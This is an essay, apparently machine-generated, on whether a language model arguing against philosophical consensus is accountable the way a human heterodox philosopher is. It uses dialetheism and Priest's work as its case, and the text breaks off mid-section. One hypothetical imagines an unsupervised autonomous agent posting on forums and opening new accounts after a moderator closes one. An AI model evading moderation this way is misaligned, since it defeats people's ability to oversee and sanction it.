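# Why AI Dissent from Philosophical Consensus Lacks the Accountability of Human Heterodoxy

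## What does it mean for someone who dissents from experts to be accountable?

Heterodoxy in philosophy is the sustained, reasoned defence of a view that most specialists reject. Philosophers who do this usually publish under their own names, their colleagues can question them, and a careless or dishonest argument can damage their standing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write arguments for the same views in seconds, for anyone who asks. A model has no job to lose and no colleagues to answer to. Whether it is enough for readers to judge the argument themselves depends on what accountability is and on how firm the opposing expert opinion is.

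### How much philosophers agree

The best evidence on philosophers' opinions comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes in full. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of those invited, about four-fifths held regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English. All respondents received 40 main questions. Another 60 questions, often more specialised, each went to a random sixth of respondents, and anyone could choose to answer more.

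Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it. The headline percentages combine both, so a firm believer counts the same as someone with a mild inclination. The percentages also exclude people who skipped a question or said they weren't familiar enough with it.

Counted this way, 81.7% think first-trimester abortion is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 79.5% believe there is an external world and reject scepticism about it, and 76.9% would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that supplied a lifetime of pleasant illusions. These are among the largest majorities in the survey. Philosophers are far more evenly divided on most questions: 51.9% favour physicalism about the mind, and no more than 37% favour any one theory of normative ethics. "Philosophical consensus" therefore has to mean a view that a large majority of specialists accept or lean towards, and even such majorities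 are rare and seldom close to unanimous.

One of the specialised questions was whether there are true contradictions. The consensus in the answers looks less clear once one accounts for who gave them.

| Answer | Respondents who gave an answer | Corrected estimate for the whole target group |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Possible, but there are none | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| There are some | 12.4% | 9.7% |
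| Other | 11.7% | about 40%, including "unfamiliar" and skipped |

Men, and philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology, were overrepresented among the respondents. Keen respondents also answered extra questions. For the corrected column, Bourget and Chalmers used only people who had the question among their compulsory fifty, reweighted them by gender and speciality, and kept skips and "unfamiliar" answers in the total. The reweighting alone lowered "impossible" from 54.2% to 44.8%, the largest correction anywhere in the survey. The orthodox view is still well supported, since about three in four of those who chose one of the three definite answers chose "impossible". But many philosophers seem to have no settled opinion, and the dissenters are roughly one in ten on either count.

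A poll of the profession is also an imperfect guide to what its specialists think. Among philosophers of religion, 78% endorse theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and the data don't show whether studying religion produces theists or theists choose to study religion. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their results point to the truth. Such a majority gives a reader some reason to expect a good argument from anyone who rejects it, but probably not much more.

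### The running example: true contradictions

Philosophers call the minority position dialetheism. It is the view that some contradictions are true, in other words that for certain sentences both the sentence and its negation are true. The usual route to it is the liar paradox, a puzzle from ancient Greece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) opens with a specimen: "The first sentence in this essay is a lie." A barer version is easier to work with:

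*This sentence is false.*

If the sentence is true, then it is false, because it describes itself as false. If it is false, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. So if every sentence is either true or false, this one is both.

Most philosophers conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. One popular repair is to drop the assumption that every sentence is true or false, and to say that the liar sentence is neither. But the problem returns with a slightly different sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that means it describes itself correctly, so it is true. Logicians call this "revenge", and someone can build a new liar sentence from any new category they invent to solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), no solution is generally accepted.

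Dialetheists, of whom Graham Priest is the best known, accept the argument as sound and conclude that the liar sentence is both true and false. They do not hold that every contradiction is true, or that every claim is, but in standard logic a single true contradiction would entail every claim. Suppose that *A* and not-*A* are both true. From *A* it follows that *A* or *B*, where *B* can be any claim, such as that Brisbane is not in Australia. Not-*A* then seems to rule out *A*, which leaves *B*. Dialetheists avoid this result by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Priest's version rejects the last step: if *A* is both true and false, the truth of not-*A* does not rule *A* out. Many logicians use paraconsistent systems without believing in true contradictions, for instance to reason from a database whose entries conflict.

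One objection is that if people may accept contradictions, critics seem unable to hold them accountable by making them give up a claim. Faced with a good argument for not-*A*, they can accept it and still keep *A*. Terence Parsons raised a related worry, that a dialetheist who answers "not *A*" may not be disagreeing with anybody. Priest replies that denying a claim is a different act from asserting its negation, and that dialetheists can do both. Dialetheists add that each contradiction needs its own evidence. There is a serious argument that the liar sentence is both true and false, but no such argument that Brisbane is outside Australia as well as in it.

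Curry's paradox remains a difficulty for dialetheists. One form of it is the sentence "If this sentence is true, then everything is true". A dialetheist cannot accept that sentence as both true and false, because if it is true then everything follows. It therefore needs a separate solution, which is awkward for a view presented as a single solution to all such paradoxes. Still, even Parsons granted that the position is coherent. Dialetheism is a good test case because most philosophers who have a view on it reject it, its defenders have worked it out in detail, and a newcomer would struggle to tell an expert defence from a fluent imitation.

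### Actor, forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word "accountability" has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official is accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to ask for reasons and pass judgement, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a body of professional peers. The relation has four parts.

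- The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, but publicity aimed at nobody in particular does not meet it.
- The forum can put questions, and can challenge both the information and the conduct.
- The forum can pass judgement.
- The actor may face consequences.

Scholars dispute whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some would stop at judgement. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes an actor whom others hold to account from one who merely volunteers information. Consequences can include rewards as well as blame, and they don't require formal sanctions. Many ombudsmen have no power to impose such sanctions but still obtain redress for people. Consequences can also be unofficial. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner facing allegations of nepotism, lost her public image and her career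 largely because of bad publicity from the process. The possibility of consequences is enough, because an actor who expects a hostile verdict tends to adjust in advance. Accountability can therefore improve an argument before anyone reads it.

A philosopher who defends dialetheism in a journal fits this definition fairly well. The author is the actor, and referees, critics and readers are the forum. The author's obligation to reply to them comes mostly from professional custom. Philosophy has no equivalent of the disciplinary tribunals that judge doctors, and the author mainly risks losing reputation.

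Accountability is different from reliability, though people often confuse the two. Some scholars equate them deliberately, calling a public service accountable when it is good, cheap and courteous, but Bovens sets that usage aside. If a railway runs on time for twenty years under a director whom nobody may question, passengers can rely on it, but it is accountable to no one. A minister who answers to parliament every week is accountable even if she is always wrong.

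Transparency comes closer to accountability, since a forum needs information, but it is not enough. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them by complaining or moving their children, but head teachers felt a growing obligation to account for themselves in public. Publication had created the beginnings of a forum, but it was unclear whether that forum could pass judgment or impose consequences.

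Causal responsibility also differs from accountability. A storm that brings a tree down on a house causes the damage but isn't accountable to anyone for it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for something a junior official did without the minister's knowledge. Accountability still involves working out who caused what. Olsen's description of it, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes "assigning causality and responsibility" along with setting standards and the capacity to sanction.

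### The same definition applied to AI

Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to artificial intelligence. An agent is accountable if a forum can request information from it about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun's model case is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 under which the English barons elected twenty-five of their number to watch over the king. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," and judges that much of today's AI fails to meet this standard.

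Kun's Houston case is an example of failed accountability, in which teachers were held accountable for scores that nobody could explain to them. The city's school district used a company's secret algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and the scores affected pay and dismissals. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated the scores. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district dropped the system about a decade after introducing it.

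Kun's chapter is ambiguous about who is accountable. At the outset the agent is the AI itself, and Kun complains that people cannot question or sanction it. In the working definition, however, the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", such as the people who developed it or the company that runs it. The second version is much easier to satisfy, because companies have lawyers, customers and something to lose. It fits a loan decision or a teacher's score better than a philosophical argument, which the company may never have seen and may have no opinion about. Kun also observes that work on accountable AI concentrates on extracting information and often leaves out the discussion between forum and agent, which makes up most of accountability in philosophy.

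### Language models, and three situations

A language model is a program that continues text. The company that develops it trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Through further training, the developer makes the model useful for answering questions and following instructions, and influences whether it takes a side on contested subjects, sets out several positions or declines to answer. The model writes an essay one piece at a time, usually with some randomness in how each piece is chosen, so the same request can produce different essays.

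The phrase "the model" can refer to several possible actors. Developers often keep one product name through a series of versions, which have different parameters and may handle the same question differently. Each version can hold vast numbers of conversations at once. What a user writes in one conversation normally doesn't change the version, though some products save notes for later use. A critic who finds a blunder in a model's defence of dialetheism therefore has no obvious place to take the complaint. The conversation may be over, and the developer may have withdrawn the version. The developer did not write the argument, and the user may not understand it. Bovens describes a similar problem in large organisations, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. He calls this the problem of many hands.

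How serious this is will depend on the setting, and three settings recur in what follows.

In one case, a student in a first logic course asks a chatbot for the best argument for dialetheism. The chatbot produces a fluent page on the liar sentence, revenge and paraconsistent logic. The student can immediately ask follow-up questions and get replies. Nobody else reads the exchange, and the student may not know enough to notice an error.

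In another case, a person has a model write a paper defending dialetheism and submits it to a philosophy journal. The editor and referees already serve as a forum, and they can identify the person who submitted the paper, but that person may be unable to defend any of it.

The last case involves an autonomous agent, a model connected to software that lets it act without a person approving each step. Its user told it to stir up interest in logic and has stopped paying attention. It posts the argument for dialetheism on discussion sites and replies to the comments. Readers see an account name and may assume a person is behind it. They can argue back, and a moderator can close the account, but the agent may then be able to open another.

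## What does a human dissenter risk, and what do readers gain from it?

If a moderator closes the agent's account, a replacement is free. A philosopher has one name and usually one career, and both suffer if colleagues find that an argument was careless or dishonest. The stake is what an arguer can lose in this way. It may benefit readers by discouraging people from publishing claims they have little confidence in, and by making them think harder about the claims they do publish. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

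### The stake as a filter

Suppose a philosopher has an argument for an unpopular thesis and has to decide whether to publish it. If the thesis stands, she gains an amount *b*, mostly in reputation. If critics refute it, she loses an amount *c*. If she keeps quiet, nothing changes. When she puts the probability that the thesis will stand at *p*, publishing is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* to her on average. This is greater than zero only if

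*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so she publishes only if she is more than 80% confident. With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero. She then has nothing to lose by publishing a thesis she thinks is almost certainly wrong, so readers cannot infer how confident she is from her decision to publish.

To see how much readers can infer, suppose that many philosophers each have an unpopular thesis in mind, and that their confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that their confidence is accurate, so that theses held with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. The gain is 1 in every case.

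| Loss if refuted | Confidence needed to publish | Share of theses published | Published theses that are right | Right theses that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20% | 90% | 64% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 81% |

When the loss is 4, readers can expect nine in ten published theses to be right, compared with one in two when there is nothing to lose. But nearly two-thirds of the right theses are never published (last column), because the people who thought of them weren't sure enough.

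All of this assumes that critics refute every false thesis, but in philosophy they don't. People have argued about the liar sentence since antiquity, for example, without settling it. Suppose critics catch only a fraction *r* of false theses, and an author whose false thesis escapes them earns the same reward as an author who was right. The threshold then falls to 1 − *b*/[*r*(*b* + *c*)]. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4 as before, it drops from 0.8 to 0.6 if critics catch half of the false theses, and to zero if they catch one in five. At zero, the stake filters out no theses, even though an author who is caught still loses as much as before.

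A philosopher's stake is therefore weak evidence that her thesis is true. Referees and critics are much better at catching other failings, such as a missing step in a proof, a quotation that misrepresents an opponent, or a refusal to address a widely noticed objection. For these, *r* is fairly high and the threshold has some force. If a logician with a reputation to lose publishes a defence of dialetheism, a student in a first logic course can reasonably expect that the formal work holds up and that the rival views resemble what their supporters believe, neither of which the student could easily check alone.

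The filter also works only on people who care what the forum thinks. Someone who self-publishes a refutation of Einstein under a real name may enjoy the experts' scorn and treat it as confirmation. Then *c* in the calculation is zero or less, even though the author is identifiable and easy to contact.

### People who are confident and wrong

Dissenters have something at stake only if audiences penalise people for being wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues tested this in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017). They start from the idea that speakers who sound confident commit themselves to accepting a penalty if their message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In three of the four experiments, two people, one confident and one not, gave participants the same advice. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice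 turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident one more. The last two experiments compared confidence with competence. Participants followed both confident and competent advisers, but after bad advice the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one.

An earlier pair of experiments found that a confident witness's mistake on one point can damage their credibility on others. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or uncertain, and in half the versions misstated when a campus thief had left the victim's room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires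 when a witness makes an error*, an uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made none. In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They preferred the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Those errors had no bearing on who caused the accident, but participants took them as a sign of how far to trust the rest of the testimony. Readers of philosophy probably do something similar when they catch an author misreporting a well-known paper.

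These experiments all depend on somebody revealing the truth, but nobody can do that for readers of a paper on true contradictions. Readers can sometimes find out whether the author had good grounds, which Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) looked at separately in *Speaker trustworthiness*. In their first experiment, 108 people read statements by two witnesses to a car accident who both identified the same man as a passenger, one of them with confidence. At first, 63% believed the confident witness over the other. After learning that both had picked the wrong man, only 22% did. Participants then learned that the real passenger had an identical twin who was a friend of the driver, which made the mistake understandable, and belief in the confident witness returned to 63%. His credibility on a six-point scale fell from 4.38 to 2.67 and recovered only to 4.07.

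In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses picked the right man this time, and the share who believed the confident one rose from 65% to 74%. Security footage then showed that the passenger had kept his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face. Belief in the confident witness fell to 49%, and his credibility dropped below that of his hesitant colleague. People marked him down for claiming more than his evidence allowed, even though he had picked the right man.

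This result suits philosophy better than the earlier ones because it shows an audience penalising unsupported confidence although the speaker was right. Critics of dialetheism have no equivalent of the identical twin or of proof that the accused was elsewhere, but they can show that a defender's confidence rests on a bad argument. The participants were still judging invented strangers for a few minutes online, with nothing at stake.

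The penalty also appears outside experiments, in scientists' careers. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared academic scientists who had had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the affected scientists' earlier papers, which were still in good standing, fell by an average of 10% relative to the comparison group. Other researchers seem to have concluded that the earlier work was probably weaker than they had thought. They could infer this only because the same person had written all the papers. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but Azoulay and colleagues found no such difference when it was for an honest mistake.

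Retractions are rare in philosophy, and journals don't withdraw a paper because its thesis turned out to be false. Philosophers lose standing less formally, through a damning review or what people say in hiring committees, and nobody has measured these losses as neatly. The pattern in science is at least what one would expect if people lose standing mostly for dishonesty.

### Whether having to answer improves the reasoning

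Expecting to be questioned doesn't always make people think more carefully. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

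Accountability helps only when people know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose opinions they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Since they can't guess which answer will please, they look for objections a well-informed critic might raise and pay more attention to evidence that doesn't fit. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

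Without those conditions, people find easier ways to cope. If they know what the audience thinks and haven't yet committed themselves, agreeing with it takes the least effort. If they have already taken a position, they may put their effort into defending it. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) count defensiveness among the perverse effects of accountability, along with a tendency to commit more resources to a failing course of action because of those already committed.

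Accountability is more helpful when writers don't know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed to a position. A philosopher who argues against a consensus is badly placed on both counts. Someone who writes about true contradictions, for example, knows that most readers reject them, and after a first book has a published position to defend. Blind refereeing, in which author and referee don't learn each other's names, only partly restores the helpful conditions, because the author can guess fairly well what an unknown referee thinks about contradictions. Accountability probably leads some potential dissenters to give up their views for bad reasons and makes some established ones more stubborn.

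Readers shouldn't assume that a dissenter with a reputation at stake has reasoned better than one without. They can rely more on the fact that other people asked questions and the answers are in print, because that doesn't depend on the dissenter's frame of mind.

### Graham Priest's record

Priest read his first paper in favour of dialetheism at a logic conference in 1976. He finished *In Contradiction*, the book that became its manifesto, in 1983, but a dozen presses rejected it before it appeared in 1987. In the interview *Graham Priest* (What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?, 2017), he says that he gave many talks in those years, each time expecting somebody in the audience to point out the obvious mistake, but nobody did. He concludes only that if dialetheism is wrong, no very simple argument will show it.

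Priest was lucky to work with Australian logicians who would consider any view, however unorthodox, and were quick to expose its weaknesses. They came close to the respected audience Tetlock describes, although they and Priest soon knew each other's views. He was also fairly safe, because he had taken a permanent job in Perth some years before he finished the book. The rejections took up his time and hurt his morale, but they didn't affect his salary.

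One objection Priest kept meeting was that if contradictions were acceptable, nobody could rationally criticise anyone. His full reply is in "What's So Bad About Contradictions?", a lecture from 1996 and 1997 that he reprinted in *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (2004), which he edited with Beall and Armour-Garb.

Priest first argues that the objection mistakes "some contradictions are acceptable" for "any contradiction is acceptable". He finds this as silly as asking someone who believes something why they don't believe everything. A critic might answer that Priest's logic allows any contradiction to be true in some possible situation. But a belief can be logically possible and still irrational, such as the belief that Priest is a fried egg.

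Priest then argues that consistency was never the only test of a belief, or even the most powerful one. Flat-earthers who have thought hard about the subject can answer every objection. They can say that sailors who thought they had gone round the world only traced a circle on a flat surface, and that light bends in space so that the earth merely looks round to astronauts. These beliefs may be perfectly consistent, but Priest suggests they are irrational because flat-earthers meet each new difficulty with a new ad hoc assumption. We therefore also judge theories by whether they are simple and fruitful, solve problems, and avoid ad hoc assumptions. Consistency is one virtue among these, and the others can outweigh it.

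His own example is the theory of truth. He accepts a very simple account, on which "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. This account produces a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence. He thinks the consistent alternatives are complicated, rely on special assumptions, and run into new versions of the paradox anyway, so he considers it more rational to accept the simple account along with its contradiction.

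In the reply, Priest then commits himself to the view that it would no longer be rational to accept the simple theory if it needed the same kind of propping up as its rivals, until it was just as complex and contrived. His willingness to accept some contradictions, he says, "would do nothing to help the matter". He also allows that someone might one day find a consistent theory without the usual problems, and that the rational thing to believe might then change.

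Priest adds that inconsistency still counts against a view, because true contradictions are rare. His evidence is that we constantly reason from "either *A* is false or *B* is true" and "*A* is true" to "*B* is true", and this seldom misleads us. In his logic, the inference can fail only when *A* is both true and false and *B* is not true. The better explanation for its reliability is that few sentences are both true and false. If it were instead that nearly every *B* is true, we would hardly ever reach a wrong conclusion about anything, and we often do. Someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs should therefore look for an alternative, and accept the contradiction only if there is nothing better. Dialetheists and their critics both have reason to want this conclusion, though a sceptic might question the assumption that we would usually notice when the inference had misled us.

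Peña, in *Graham Priest's `Dialetheism'*, complains that Priest's book doesn't make clear which reasons against a belief are good ones. The lecture names several, but Priest denies that anyone could turn them into a procedure for assessing contradictions or anything else. How simple or contrived a theory is remains a matter of judgement, and a determined defender can always judge in his own favour. Still, critics can now hold Priest to a standard he has endorsed in print. Curry's paradox is an obvious place to start, because dialetheists can't solve it by calling the troublesome sentence both true and false. If their remedy looks contrived, that counts against Priest by his own standard.

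The exchanges have continued ever since. Matti Eklund attacked the arguments of *In Contradiction* in 2002, and Beall and Priest replied in *Not so deep inconsistency* (2007). *Graham Priest on Dialetheism and Paraconsistency* (2019) contains more than thirty chapters by others on Priest's work, and Priest answers the contributors in a final chapter. Other philosophers have taken up some of the defence. In *In Defence of Dialetheism*, Martin responds to two more recent critics, Beziau and Tkaczyk. He argues that Beziau confuses being true in a logician's formal interpretation with simply being true, and that Tkaczyk misdescribes the arguments dialetheists give.

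After forty years of this, most philosophers remain unconvinced, and only about one in ten were dialetheists in the 2020 survey. A newcomer can still learn a lot from the record without following all the logic. The obvious objections were answered decades ago by someone who also said what would change his mind. A reader who distrusts one reply can look at how he handled the other objections.

His case also reflects selection bias. A dialetheist who gave up after the sixth publisher's rejection would have left no record, and nobody knows how many heterodox philosophers gave up in similar ways.

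### Philosophers with little to lose

Many human dissenters, like Priest, do not have a job at risk, which makes the contrast with a chatbot harder to draw. Tenure, a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause, exists partly so that academics can say unpopular things without losing their jobs, so it lowers *c*. A surprising thesis also brings more attention than a safe one if it survives, which raises *b*. If a tenured professor stands to gain 4 and lose 1, the threshold is only 0.2, and publication is weak evidence of conviction.

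Philosophers also don't face heavy penalties for being wrong. Priest says cheerfully that when he works out that he was wrong, he will "just get another paper out of it". A profession that rewards people for correcting themselves is probably healthy, and the reward gives its members a reason to keep answering critics. But the penalty that is supposed to deter philosophers from publishing bad arguments is mild for anyone who has a secure post and admits mistakes.

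The *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, founded by Francesca Minerva, Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, reduces the author's risk further. It referees submissions like other academic journals but lets authors publish under a pseudonym to protect their careers or safety. Authors may reveal themselves later, or never. Readers of a pseudonymous article can't compare it with the author's earlier work, and if it proves dishonest, they can't adjust their view of the author's other work, as the scientists did after retractions. They still have the referees' judgement, and the editors have put the journal's reputation behind the article. The author can also reply to critics under the same pseudonym. Such an author is less accountable than a named one, and a philosopher who finds this acceptable can't insist that every published argument needs a named author with something to lose.

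Alexandra Plakias, in *Publishing without belief* (2019), goes further and defends philosophers who publish arguments they don't believe. She finds nothing inherently wrong with the practice and no convincing case that it does harm. In ordinary conversation, people seem to expect belief. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe experiments by Markus Kneer in which participants thought a speaker was entitled to assert something false if the speaker believed it and had good grounds, but not to assert something on poor grounds, even sincerely. Publishing a philosophy paper may be more like offering an argument for consideration than vouching for its conclusion.

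If Plakias is right, readers can't infer from publication that the author believes the thesis, and the threshold calculation needs another interpretation. The author is gambling that colleagues will find the argument competent and worth discussing. An author who defends true contradictions without believing in them can lose that gamble as badly as Priest could. She may be less inclined to spend forty years answering objections, but she could still do so, and her private doubts wouldn't make her answers worse.

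Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) is the best example of a dissenting argument that didn't depend on its author's track record. Gettier had published next to nothing. Many philosophers then took knowledge to be true belief that the believer has good reason to hold, and he gave two counterexamples in three pages. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but hardly anyone would say he knew it.

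Gettier published almost nothing afterwards and left others to carry on the enormous debate he had started, but this did not weaken his example. Readers can see its force without knowing logic or the literature and without trusting Gettier, so it would have worked just as well if his reputation had been terrible.

Anyone can check part of the case for dialetheism, because the step from "This sentence is false" to a contradiction takes only three lines. But Priest's conclusion also depends on his claim that the many consistent theories of truth are all more contrived than his and all fail to escape the paradox. A reader would need months to check that comparison, and in the meantime has to take somebody's word that it is fair. It then helps to know that Priest has something to lose by rigging it, and that defenders of those theories have had decades to object.

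### Dissent that never appears

If dissenters must risk enough to impress readers, some who are right will not publish. How much this matters depends on what the penalty is for. Priest worries that graduate students, who mostly want jobs in philosophy, play safe by slightly adjusting something well established. *c* is largest for them. If so, the profession hears dissent mainly from people with secure posts, who risk the least and formed their views some time ago.

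Authors can avoid a penalty for carelessness by being careful, but care doesn't protect them from a penalty for the view itself. Suppose an author loses a further *d* simply for holding an unpopular opinion, right or wrong. The threshold becomes (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, a *d* of one half raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. If *d* reaches 1, it cancels everything she could gain by being right, so even an author who is certain has no reason to publish. In this simple calculation, the few who still publish at a threshold of 0.9 are more likely to be right, but the penalty is an inefficient way to get reliable arguments because it drives off careful authors along with careless ones.

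Philosophers do report being treated badly for their political views. Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues, in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (2020), surveyed 794 people in the field internationally. Three-quarters leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates. Participants across the spectrum said they had experienced hostility over their politics, sometimes from their own side. About half thought ideological discrimination against colleagues was unjustified, but a significant minority said they would be willing to discriminate. The survey relied on self-reports, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. It also asked about political views, so it is poor evidence of how philosophers treat someone with an unusual theory of truth.

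A dispute in 2026 concerned a narrower area, the philosophy of sex and gender. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen wrote a report on philosophy for a commission, set up at the request of the chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University, that was examining whether humanities scholars put political goals ahead of knowledge. *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy* (Weinberg, 2026) says they found the discipline "generally healthy" in the respects that concerned the commission, with this field the one main exception. They say an orthodoxy has formed there around several claims, above all that trans women are women and that society and the law should treat them as such for every purpose. They accuse its defenders of excluding dissenters from conferences, denouncing them online and pressing journals and publishers not to print their work. They argue that this opposition aims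 to suppress discussion and doesn't engage with the arguments. In Bovens's terms, they are accusing the forum of imposing consequences without first questioning the dissenters.

Weinberg thinks Fine and Rosen overlook the internet's role. Many philosophers who write about trans people are also activists, and they post their papers and their political attacks in the same places. Some gender-critical philosophers, who reject parts of that orthodoxy, have publicly mocked and misgendered trans colleagues, and some of their opponents have vilified them in return, though Weinberg doesn't suggest that the two sides have behaved equally badly. He argues that people who have been treated this way can hardly be expected to assume good faith at a conference, and that refusing to share a platform may then be rational, even if regrettable.

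The disagreement is partly about what the penalty is for. Colleagues who shun a philosopher for insulting them are holding that philosopher accountable for conduct, and anyone can avoid that penalty by being civil. The extra penalty *d* applies when colleagues shun a civil philosopher for the thesis itself. Fine and Rosen's cases probably include some of both, but each would need to be examined separately.

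Until someone has done that, outsiders can't easily tell why other philosophers in the field are silent. They may have no good arguments against the majority, or they may have decided that publishing them isn't worth the trouble. If the second reason explains their silence, the consensus deserves less deference than its size suggests. Dialetheists have had an easier time. Most English-speaking philosophers once thought their view too outrageous to take seriously, but what they say about the liar sentence has little bearing on most people's politics.

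## What is missing when a language model argues the dissenting side?

Suppose a chatbot writes a page arguing that the liar sentence is both true and false, and misdescribes one of the consistent theories of truth it rejects. A reader who found that mistake in Priest's work could complain only to Priest. The chatbot's reader could complain to the model, the company that developed it, or the person who asked for the page. The model will reply, but it probably has nothing to lose. The developer could lose a lot but has never seen the page, and the page may have misled the person who asked for it.

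### Whether a model can assert anything

To assert something is to put it forward as true. People who do so take on an obligation to others to give reasons if challenged and to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers who ask whether anyone can hold a model to account have therefore often started with whether it can assert anything.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. People use chatbots largely because their answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to use language for different purposes, since a falsehood that counts as an error in an answer is harmless in a story. And after making a claim, they behave much as people do. They usually defend and explain it, and retract it when someone shows that it has no support.

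Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models cannot assert. They treat assertion as a social practice with norms and set two requirements for taking part. The speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative. It must also be open to sanction by those it deals with.

A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its output is just to be probable. But developers usually train models further. If they train a model to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, its outputs may acquire a descriptive function, so a finished chatbot can meet the requirement.

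The second requirement is where Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail. On their account, as Williams and Bayne report it, a sanction involves three conditions:

- The audience keeps track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, so it meets the first condition. Some chatbots may meet the second, because people rate sample answers during training and the ratings change how the model answers later. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third, because they have no interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its credibility and it responds, but nobody would say they had sanctioned it, because nothing can go well or badly for a thermometer.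 To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about something in itself or its surroundings, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think chatbots meet either requirement.

People who don't mind being wrong look like counterexamples to Butlin and Viebahn's argument. A self-published critic of Einstein who enjoys the experts' scorn is surely still asserting that Einstein was wrong. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility is against his interests even if he doesn't mind, because he may one day need people to believe him. They can't say this of a model unless it has interests, and nobody knows how to settle whether it does. Their argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that anyone can sanction a model, but doesn't prove that no one can.

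The third condition matters partly because a speaker who would suffer from losing credibility has a reason to be careful about points nobody has checked yet. Correction can still improve something that has nothing to lose, as recalibration improves a thermometer. Training can make a model careful about unchecked points too, but only as far as what it learned from rated answers carries over to them.

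Williams and Bayne think the mixed result shows that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is partway to asserting something, but doesn't fully grasp the words or care much about reputation. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same broad category, though with different strengths and weaknesses. They acknowledge the worry that the thermometer might then qualify too. It lacks most of the other features, though, since it can't give reasons for a reading or retract one in reply to an objection. But even if chatbots do make proto-assertions, they still lack a stake in what they say. Parents may believe a toddler about the zoo, but they don't hold the toddler accountable for the report as they would an adult.

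### Commitment and cooperation

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of moral responsibility. He argues that only an agent capable of commitment can be responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed to a course of action and can answer for it, whereas someone who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker and the ability to recognise one's actions as one's own.

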